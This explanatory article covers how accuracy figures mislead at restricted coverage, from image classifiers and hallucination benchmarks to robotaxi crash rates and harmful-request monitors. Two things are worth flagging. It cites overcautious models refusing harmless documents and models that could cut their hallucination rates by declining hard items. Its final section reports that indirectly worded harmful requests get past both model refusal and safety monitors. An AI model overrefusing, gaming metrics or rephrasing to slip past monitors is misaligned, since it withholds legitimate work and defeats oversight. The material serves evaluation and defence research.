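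### Reading one accuracy figure at one coverage

In an experiment from November 2026, Gogulapati used a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 92.92% of 10,000 test images. Gogulapati used 1,000 separate labelled images to choose a threshold meant to keep the error rate among accepted images below 5%. With a score based on the entropy of the softmax outputs, the system accepted 84.82% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong.

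Its accuracy was therefore 97.95% at 84.82% coverage. For a new image from the same source that the system accepts, this is a good estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Multiplying coverage by the error rate gives a generalized risk of 1.7%, or about 174 silent failures in the 10,000 images. The system declined 1,518 images. Its accuracy at full coverage implies that this avoided about 534 errors but lost about 984 correct answers. If people classified the declined images instead and got 10% of them wrong, the overall error rate would be about 3.3%, compared with 7.1% for the classifier alone. None of these figures can be calculated from the 97.95% accuracy without the coverage.

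An accuracy figure reported with its coverage is still only one point on the risk-coverage curve. A second system with lower accuracy at 85% coverage might do better at 60%, so a buyer who needs a different threshold has to know the risk at that threshold. The overall accuracy would also be the same whether the 174 errors were spread evenly or concentrated in one kind of image. An evaluator would have to report accuracy and coverage for each kind separately to find out, and a rare kind may have too few accepted images for a reliable estimate.

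The observed error rate among accepted images was close to 2%, but Gogulapati's method gives at least 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 5%. With 250 labelled images instead of 1,000, two of the five scores could not meet the 5% target at any threshold. The guarantee holds only if future images come from the same source as the labelled ones. Gogulapati tested no corrupted or otherwise shifted images, so a user with a different camera would need new labelled photographs to find out whether the threshold still works.

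## Language models that may decline to answer

A chatbot can abstain by saying that it doesn't know. With an image classifier, a tester can move the confidence threshold and trace the whole risk–coverage curve. A language model usually settles for itself which questions to answer, so a test gives only one level of coverage, and the ranking of two models can depend on which score the tester reports. This matters most in hallucination benchmarks, which measure how often models make plausible but false statements. (Refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour, with its own tests.)

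### Three scores from one set of replies

A factual benchmark typically asks short questions with a single right answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes one that sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, add a category for partly correct replies and use a language model to grade them all. One of their questions asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. If the model being tested replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, that counts as not attempted.

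Leaving partly correct replies aside, suppose a model gets c of N questions right and i wrong, and declines the rest. There are three common ways to score it:

accuracy over all questions = c/N

accuracy given an attempt = c/(c + i)

error rate over all questions = i/N

Accuracy given an attempt is one minus the selective risk, and the error rate over all questions is the generalized risk. Here are the scores of three imaginary models on 100 questions:

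| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy over all questions | Accuracy given an attempt | Error rate over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 67% | 30% |
| B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5% | 50% | 5% |

Model A has the highest accuracy over all questions, B has the highest accuracy on the questions it attempts, and C has the lowest error rate. The three scores can rank even two models differently, as A beats B on the first score but loses to it on the other two. This difference in ranking occurs only when one model gives both more right answers and more wrong answers than the other.

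Accuracy given an attempt is the easiest of the three measures to inflate. It is an in-domain score in which the domain is whichever questions the model answers. A model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 99 would score 100%.

### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying a research paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer about half the questions, while o4-mini declined almost none. All the figures below come from the post except accuracy given an attempt, which follows from the others.

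| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Accuracy given an attempt | 45.8% | 24.2% |
| Error rate over all questions | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini would rank slightly higher than the newer model on accuracy alone. For every 100 questions, it attempted 51 more, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. The newer model declined half the questions but was still unreliable on the rest, getting more than half of them wrong.

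*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers might end up with models like o4-mini. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", declining is never the best strategy. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday gives a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while declining gives no chance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They conclude that adding more hallucination tests will do little to reduce hallucination while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

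The proof concerns the best strategy on a test and doesn't establish how much these tests influence training. gpt-5-thinking-mini shows that a developer can build a model that often declines to answer, even though most benchmarks penalize declining. The two OpenAI models also differ in more than their willingness to guess, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from incentives.

### Stating a penalty for wrong answers

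Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. A target of 50% means a penalty of one point, 75% means three points and 90% means nine. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as two, but its own formula makes it three.)

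The SAT once had penalties of this kind, and some Indian entrance exams have used them too. Kalai and colleagues want to state the target explicitly and build it into mainstream benchmarks, such as the software test SWE-bench, instead of adding separate tests with unstated penalties. An evaluator could then run the same questions at several targets to see whether the model declines more as the penalty rises. That would also give several points on the risk–coverage curve.

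The size of the penalty can decide which model comes first. These are the total scores of the three imaginary models, assuming they give the same replies whatever the penalty:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence target | A | B | C | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −30 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −210 | −50 | −40 | 0 |

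Of the two OpenAI models, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.04 points. With a penalty of one point, however, it scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51, so a program that declined every question would beat both.

Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of a wrong answer. They consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and the user, and they accept somewhat arbitrary targets as long as the instructions state them.

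### How Vectara counts documents that a model won't summarize

For its *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023), the software company Vectara tested whether models add false claims when they summarize a text. It sent 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, to 12 models. For 169 of the documents, at least one model refused to write a summary. Vectara attributes the refusals to content filters that reacted to trigger words, since none of the documents contained illicit material. It scored every model on the remaining 831 documents and listed each model's answer rate, or coverage, in a separate column.

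This rule compares all the models on the same documents and stops a model from improving its score by refusing difficult ones. But one overcautious model can remove documents from every model's test. Google's Palm-Chat refused 11.2% of the documents, or about 112, while GPT-4's score was based on only 831 documents even though it summarized all 1,000. Epstein's rule of dropping questions that no model answered correctly had a similar flaw.

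The effect on the leading models was small but visible. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both hallucinated on 25 of the 831 documents (3.0%). Both models had summarized every document in the full set, and Vectara notes that GPT-4 Turbo was about 0.3% worse when all of them were counted. That is roughly three extra hallucinated summaries, all among the documents that the main score left out.

Nearly two years later, Vectara relaunched the leaderboard with more than 7,700 longer and more varied articles. Under the new instructions, models should reply that they cannot summarize a text if its content is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient. Vectara now calculates each model's hallucination rate on only the articles it summarized, so two models' rates can come from different articles. *Hallucination leaderboard*, a summary by the software vendor DEV.co, still lists the answer rate among the published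 measures and dates the latest update to May 2026.

Vectara warns that a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles, and its chart of the top 25 models included only those with answer rates of at least 95%. This cutoff limits the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 100 of 1,000 articles. If it refused 50 of those 100 and nothing else, its hallucination rate would fall from 10% to 5.3%, and its 95% answer rate would still meet the cutoff. No real model could identify its own failures that well, but even a rough tendency to refuse complex articles would lower its rate, because hallucination rates were consistently higher on them.

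### AA-Omniscience in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, deducts one point for each wrong answer in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Jackson and colleagues put 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics to 36 models, and told the models to answer only if confident. The net score is 100·(c − i)/N for c correct and i incorrect answers to N questions, with partly correct answers counting as zero. Only three models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have come fourth, but every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

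They also publish a "hallucination rate", which differs from all three scores defined above. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of all questions.

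The same calculation for two real models shows that a more cautious model can make fewer errors but be less reliable when it answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on 16% of the questions and wrong on about 22%, while Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36% and wrong on about 31%. Excluding partly correct answers, about 42% of Haiku's answers were right, compared with 54% of Opus's.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. The remaining figures in this table follow from the formulas.

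| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Declined or partly correct | about 37% | about 10% |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | about 93% | about 76% |

Carbon leads because it makes far fewer errors, even though it gives fewer right answers. Fable 5.1 would score higher than Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.

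These percentages describe hard questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and the company removed "saturated" ones, which had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. Most models scored lower as a result, so the scores aren't comparable with those from 2025. Because this exclusion rule works against the models, their error rates on everyday questions may well be lower than the table suggests.

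### Whether abstaining deserves credit

Many researchers regard declining to answer as the safe behaviour and would want a test to reward it. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) call the ability to selectively refuse when source documents are flawed critical for safety, and find that even leading models struggle to do so. OpenAI states that errors are worse than abstentions.

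If the concern is harm from wrong answers, its SimpleQA figures support this view. For every 100 questions, o4-mini gives 75 wrong answers and gpt-5-thinking-mini gives 26. Suppose users take the declined questions to another source that is wrong a share r of the time. Total errors are then 26 + 52r with gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75 + r with o4-mini, so gpt-5-thinking-mini leads to fewer errors unless the other source is wrong more than 96% of the time.

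A model can avoid errors without being useful, because declining a question doesn't answer it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page showed the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that was not among the top three for either accuracy or net score. A model of that size can probably answer few of the questions correctly, so its low rate must come mostly from declining. Similarly, Vectara acknowledges that a summarization program that only copied text from the original would have a perfect score for factual consistency.

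A penalty of k points for a wrong answer already gives credit for declining. Adding k to every score and dividing by 1 + k leaves the ranking of the models unchanged, but a right answer is now worth 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" k/(1 + k), which equals the confidence target t. AA-Omniscience's penalty of one point therefore makes declining worth half a right answer, which may be too little for questions about drug doses and too much for trivia questions.

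Artificial Analysis also gives credit for declining in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that declined every question would get a third of the credit available from these two measures, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

A developer who claims that a model makes fewer false statements should therefore report the error rate over all questions, and one who claims that it is more useful should report accuracy over all questions. By these measures, Gemini 4 Carbon makes fewer false statements than Claude Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.1 is more useful on its own. The second comparison could change if users can take the questions a model does not answer to another source. If that source could answer more than about a third of them correctly, users who started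 with Carbon would end up with more right answers than those who started with Fable 5.1, as well as fewer wrong answers from the model.

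## Crash rates of automated vehicles inside their operating limits

Unlike a chatbot, which receives a question before declining it, an automated vehicle may never meet the driving it can't handle, because its developer decides in advance where and when it will run. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, which is the driving equivalent of an applicability domain. It covers the roads, weather, speeds and places in which the vehicle is meant to drive. A robotaxi's domain might include the ordinary streets of one city but exclude motorways and snow.

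Evaluators usually compare the crashes per mile of automated vehicles with those of human drivers. But a national average for human driving includes every road and every kind of weather, and crash risk varies greatly between them. Comparison with that average makes a vehicle seem safer than it is if it drives only on the safer roads, and less safe than it is if it drives mainly in dense city traffic, where crashes are more common.

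### A system that looks safer because of where it drives

Suppose human drivers have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2.5 on other roads, and do a quarter of their driving on motorways. An automated system does 90% of its driving on motorways.

| | Crash rate on motorways | Crash rate on other roads | Share of miles on motorways | Overall crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 0.5 | 2.5 | 25% | 2.0 |
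| System that is equally safe on each road type | 0.5 | 2.5 | 90% | 0.7 |
| System with 50% more crashes on each road type | 0.75 | 3.75 | 90% | 1.05 |

The first system's overall crash rate is 65% lower than that of human drivers, although it is no safer than they are on any road. The second system is less safe than human drivers on every road, but its overall crash rate per mile is still about half theirs.

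An evaluator can correct for this by working out how often people would crash if they drove the system's mix of roads:

matched human rate = Σⱼ sⱼ·hⱼ

Here sⱼ is the share of the system's miles on road type j, and hⱼ is the human crash rate on that type. In the example, the matched rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.5, or 0.7. The first system's advantage disappears, and the second crashes 50% more often than people would. Roads that the system never uses have a share of zero, so they don't affect the human rate.

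### Waymo's comparisons

Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2024, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared crash rates over 7.14 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. According to Jang's summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile. The team's next study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

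By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes these rates, in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
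| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding motorways. It then divides each area into small map cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. This is the calculation above, with places instead of road types. Because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

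The estimated reduction depends heavily on which city's benchmark is used. The human injury benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates are similar, at 0.56 and 0.67. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco rate with the Phoenix benchmark would give a reduction of 66% instead of 90%.

### An independent check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. It covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, and excluded motorways from both the human crashes and the human mileage. Companies must report even trivial bumps involving automated cars, so the team read the descriptions of 736 incidents from all companies and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them to the police.

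By this standard, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo's miles were distributed across the cities differently from human drivers' miles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the overall human rate to about 3.84, which makes Waymo's rate 67% lower.

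The two sets of human injury rates can be compared to check Waymo's benchmark. The middle column removes Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes because Teoh and colleagues made no such adjustment.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the adjustment | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

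The figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles agree closely, but in San Francisco Waymo's figure is 3.6 times as high as that of Teoh and colleagues. The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. The years and the handling of incomplete records also differ, so geography may not explain the whole gap. If it explains most of it, using the whole urbanized area made Waymo look worse in San Francisco than it was, which would help explain the low figure of 35%.

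### What the matching leaves open

Excluding motorways still leaves a wide range of roads. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. A fifth of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, compared with none of Waymo's. Their comparison does not account for this difference, though Waymo's map cells may capture some of it.

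Neither study could match Waymo and human driving by time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual totals. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. If Waymo drives more at night than people do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. The size of this effect is unknown without human mileage by hour.

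Weather, by contrast, probably favors the robotaxis. None of the cities gets much snow, so snow gives neither side an advantage, but a robotaxi company can stop driving in bad conditions. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because of floods. People who drove through the floods were still counted in the human crash rate. Such days are rare, so the effect on the average is likely to be small. The figures include crashes in conditions the car can't handle, because Waymo counts every driverless mile, not just those it later judges suitable. This is stricter than the Ames challenges, in which vendors could leave difficult chemicals out of their scores.

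Empty cars also lower the injury rate. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Six of those caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Across driverless crashes from all operators, Jang found that occupancy accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between automated and human-driven vehicles. Cars with passengers may also take different routes at different times, so part of the 42% may have other causes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries. This is good evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of the result.

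Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare separately. At the human rate in the same study, people would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so the fact that Waymo had none is only weak evidence that its rate is lower. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. It is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing typical driving with Waymo's, but it can't show whether the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

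### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. For 2022, Tesla reported 0.18 accidents per million miles with Autopilot engaged and 1.53 for the average US vehicle. The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023) notes that the Autopilot miles were mostly on highways, while the US average covered all roads. Tesla was still making this kind of comparison in late 2025, when it claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 702,000 for US drivers, a ratio of nine, according to Hareyan in Torque News.

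Critics had long objected to the mismatch. The Verge explained that crashes are more common on city streets than on the highways where drivers mostly use Autopilot. In November 2025 Tesla began to publish separate highway and non-highway figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable system that also works on local roads. It also defined a major collision as one in which airbags or similar restraints deploy. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* reports that a crash counts against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds beforehand. This keeps a crash in the record even if the driver took over just before the impact.

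The new US average also has problems. Tesla divides national mileage by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Many of those vehicles had no airbag deployment, so the US average includes milder crashes than Tesla's own figure. National sources also don't separate highway driving in a way that fits Tesla's categories, so Tesla uses the split from its own customers' driving. For example, if manually driven Teslas crash half as often on highways as they do overall, Tesla assumes that the same is true of all US drivers. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could raise or lower the US average.

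In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman calls the separation by road type "a good start" but objects to the vehicles used for comparison. Cars in the US average are typically more than 12 years old, and many lack modern safety features. Tesla's figure for its own cars without active safety features comes from models made before 2014, not from new cars with the features turned off.

Tesla replies that the fairest comparison is with its own cars driven manually, which are measured with the same sensors and definitions, and that the US average only reinforces the result. The Verge gives 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD and 699,000 for the average US driver, a ratio of 7.3. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives a slightly later figure of about 2.2 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features,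 which lowers the ratio to about 2.3.

Even this comparison needs matching by road. EVwire published Tesla's European collision counts, from which the last column follows.

| Roads | FSD collisions | FSD distance (million km) | Manual collisions | Manual distance (million km) | Manual rate ÷ FSD rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 3 | 65.5 | 137 | 578.1 | 5.2 |
| Other roads | 9 | 36.6 | 490 | 717.6 | 2.8 |
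| All | 12 | 102.1 | 627 | 1,295.7 | 4.1 |

Tesla's headline figure is that manual drivers have 4.1 times the collision rate of drivers using FSD. But drivers using FSD did 64% of their distance on highways, compared with 45% for manual drivers. At the manual rates for each kind of road, the distance driven with FSD would have produced about 40 collisions. There were 12, so adjusting for road type lowers the ratio to 3.4. Because there were so few FSD collisions, the 95% interval is wide, from about 1.9 to 6.5. FSD had a lower collision rate on both kinds of road. Tesla's later dashboard, *Article 39*, reports major collision rates 40% to 69% lower than for manual driving with active safety features, across all its road classes.

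Matching by road can't remove the driver's influence on the collision rate. The driver chooses when to switch the system on and may avoid using it in heavy rain or at awkward junctions. The driver also prevents some crashes by taking over, and the five-second rule counts only the takeovers that fail. The collision rate therefore describes the driver and the system together, on trips where the driver chose to use the system. It may be a fair guide for someone who plans to supervise FSD in the same way, but it can't establish how safe the car would be without supervision.

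### What official reports leave out

Companies that test automated cars in California have had to report their mileage and their disengagements, the times when the automation switched off or a test driver took over. Journalists and investors have often wanted to rank companies by miles per disengagement. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why the reports can't support such a ranking. Each company chose its own routes and conditions, so it could improve its figure by testing on easier streets. Reporting practices also varied, and the historical reports left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation. The paper proposes an "evaluation contract" to guard against such misuse.

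The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports from companies using automated driving since 2021. It doesn't require them to report mileage, so the reports provide crash counts but not crash rates. Teoh and colleagues found 64 crashes involving driverless cars from Waymo and 41 involving those from its former rival Cruise that were or might have been worth reporting to the police. Without Cruise's mileage, they could not tell which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

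Several companies may report the same crash, and removing repeats reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Companies also redact their crash descriptions in part or in full. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting, so counts from before and after the change aren't comparable.

Jang identifies two more ways to misread the crash data. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, but Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only "none" for 2021–2024 would get 455 Waymo incidents and just one from another company. Towing is also a poor sign of severity. Tow trucks removed only the automated vehicle in 791 crashes and only the other party's vehicle in 159. Companies may tow a lightly damaged automated vehicle because it can't resume driving itself.

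### Restricting the comparator

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives fifteen recommendations for comparisons based on crashes that have already happened. They cover data quality, openness about methods and the interpretation of results. Researchers from universities, insurers and the industry wrote the checklist, and several of them worked for Waymo or Cruise, including the lead author, who is at Waymo.

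Studies must address differences in crash reporting and use the same units for human drivers and automated vehicles. The average police-reported crash in the US involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for a robotaxi fleet inflates the fleet's relative crash rate by a factor of 1.8. Studies must also state which places and road types they cover, say whether a human was supervising, and discuss the limits of how far their results apply. Scanlon and colleagues say that results from supervised cars can't support claims about driverless ones.

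They list matching driving conditions as "recommended" instead of "required", perhaps because data on human mileage by hour or weather often don't exist. A study could therefore meet every requirement while comparing motorway driving with driving on all roads, as long as it acknowledged the mismatch. The worked example shows that such a study could get the direction of the difference in crash rates wrong.

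In the earlier cases, the main remedy for a restricted test set was to find out what happened to the excluded inputs. A comparison between two drivers can be fair without this information, as long as both face the same restriction. Waymo's record supports the claim that its cars crash less often than people do on the streets where the cars operate. Eric Teoh limited his claim in the same way when he told Claims Journal that the cars have lower crash rates "in the areas they operate".

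Waymo's 68% lower crash rate doesn't cover motorways, where about 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the study areas happened. If automated cars took over all the other driving in those areas and kept the same advantage, total police-reported crashes would fall by about 53%, because people would still be driving on the motorways. Waymo has begun to drive on motorways and plans to report those results separately, but it has too few miles there for a comparison. Its crash rate on city streets is not evidence that it is safer than people at motorway speeds.

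## Monitors for harmful requests and for deception

Most of the methods above looked better on a restricted test set than they would in use, but for the monitors that guard chatbots, the full test set can also overstate performance. Developers usually protect a deployed chatbot against harmful requests in two ways. They train the model to refuse them, and they add a separate monitor that checks each request and flags those the model shouldn't answer. A user gets a harmful answer only if both protections fail on the same request.

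Evaluators usually score a monitor by its recall on a benchmark of harmful prompts. Suppose the model would refuse 90 of 100 such prompts on its own. A monitor that flags 89 of those 90 and one of the other ten has 90% recall, but the model still answers nine harmful requests. With a second monitor that flags 51 of the 90 and nine of the other ten, recall is only 60%, but the model answers only one.

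Let a be the share of harmful requests that the model answers, r_ans the monitor's recall on those, and r_ref its recall on the ones the model refuses. Then

recall on the whole benchmark = a·r_ans + (1 − a)·r_ref

share of requests that get past both layers = a·(1 − r_ans)

When the model refuses most of the prompts, r_ref makes up most of the benchmark score, but the second formula doesn't contain it. Flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway may help an operator notice a user who keeps trying, but it doesn't prevent a harmful answer.

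### Seven monitors on answered and refused requests

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured the two kinds of recall separately. The study used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each worded indirectly, directly and bluntly with the same intent. Karne gave every version to the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times and counted a version as answered if at least one reply gave the requested help. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

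Four of the seven monitors were text guards, which are language models that classify the text of a request. Two were activation probes, which are small classifiers that take the target model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing the request) as input. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares those activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

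| Monitor | Indirect: all 647 | Indirect: 307 refused | Indirect: 340 answered | Direct: all 647 | Direct: 576 refused | Direct: 71 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% | 77% | 83% | 35% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% | 89% | 91% | 69% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% | 88% | 89% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% | 74% | 78% | 39% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% | 79% | 84% | 35% |
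| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% | 94% | 97% | 68% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% | 72% | 78% | 28% |

The text guards caught 4% to 55% of the indirect versions that the model answered and 26% to 63% of those it refused. The three monitors that read activations caught about as many of the refused ones as the best text guards, or slightly more, but fewer than a quarter of the answered ones.

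The direct versions are closer to an ordinary benchmark. Gemma answered 71 of them, compared with 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording. Llama Guard 3 caught 77% of the direct versions. At that rate it would have missed about 16 of the 71 answered requests, but it missed about 46. The attention probe ranks first on the full set and third on the answered requests, though the top three are only about four requests apart on the answered requests, so their order is uncertain. The gap between third and fourth place is 29 points on the answered requests and nine on the full set, so the full set hides much of the difference between the better and worse monitors. The AUC hides it too, since all seven monitors scored at least 0.94 on the direct versions.

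Indirect requests may be milder, in which case the model is right to answer them. Karne checked this with the 344 requests that the model refused when they were blunt but answered in another version. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344 both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people who read 200 of the answers rated nearly all of them harmful. The monitors may also be catching the more serious requests, which the model refuses as well. But when Karne sorted the requests into eight kinds of harm, the text guards together caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones in every group. Seriousness can still vary within a group, so this result weakens that explanation without ruling it out.

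Karne proposes that both layers treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations on indirect requests that the model had answered, using the average difference between blunt and indirect versions. The share of requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text stayed the same. A random shift of the same size had no effect. Karne considers this result consistent with the explanation but not proof of it, because it comes from one intervention on one guard.

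If monitors share a weakness, adding more of them won't help much. gpt-oss-safeguard alone let 153 of the 344 requests through. All seven monitors together let 184 through when Karne tightened their thresholds to keep the combined false positive rate at 1%. The QSAR tools in the Ames challenge similarly tended to miss the same mutagens.

### What recall on answered requests depends on

Which requests get answered depends on the model. Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect versions. The text guards read only the request, so their verdicts stayed the same, but their scores changed. Llama Guard 3 caught refused requests at 6.4 times the rate of answered ones with Gemma, but at 3.4 times the rate with Qwen3-32B. A guard's vendor therefore can't publish one figure that holds for every customer, and an operator has to measure it again after changing the model.

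A subset can also be too small to use. Gemma answered only 12 of the blunt versions, so each request changes recall by about eight percentage points. Llama Guard 3's recall of 50% there means it caught six. Eight replies per request may also be too few. If the model would help one time in ten, there is a 43% chance that all eight replies are refusals, which puts the request in the wrong group.

Karne began with 714 requests and dropped 67. In 29 cases, mostly on biological topics, the language model preparing the versions refused to write them. Those 29 requests may be among the most dangerous, and the results don't show how either layer would handle them. All the requests were single messages in English.

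The false positive rate is also an in-domain score, because it applies to harmless prompts like those in WildChat. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the harmless prompts in a second collection of conversations. When Karne reset the thresholds to flag 1% of those prompts, WildGuard let through 258 of the 344 requests instead of 177, and Qwen3Guard let through 330 instead of 245.

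### Retraining a guard and the cost in false alarms

Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The table gives recall on the 105 indirect test requests that Gemma answered, with the threshold again set to flag 1% of the WildChat prompts. The last column uses 250 harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to kill a Python process.

| Training | Recall on answered requests | False alarms on indirectly worded harmless prompts | False alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words |
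|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
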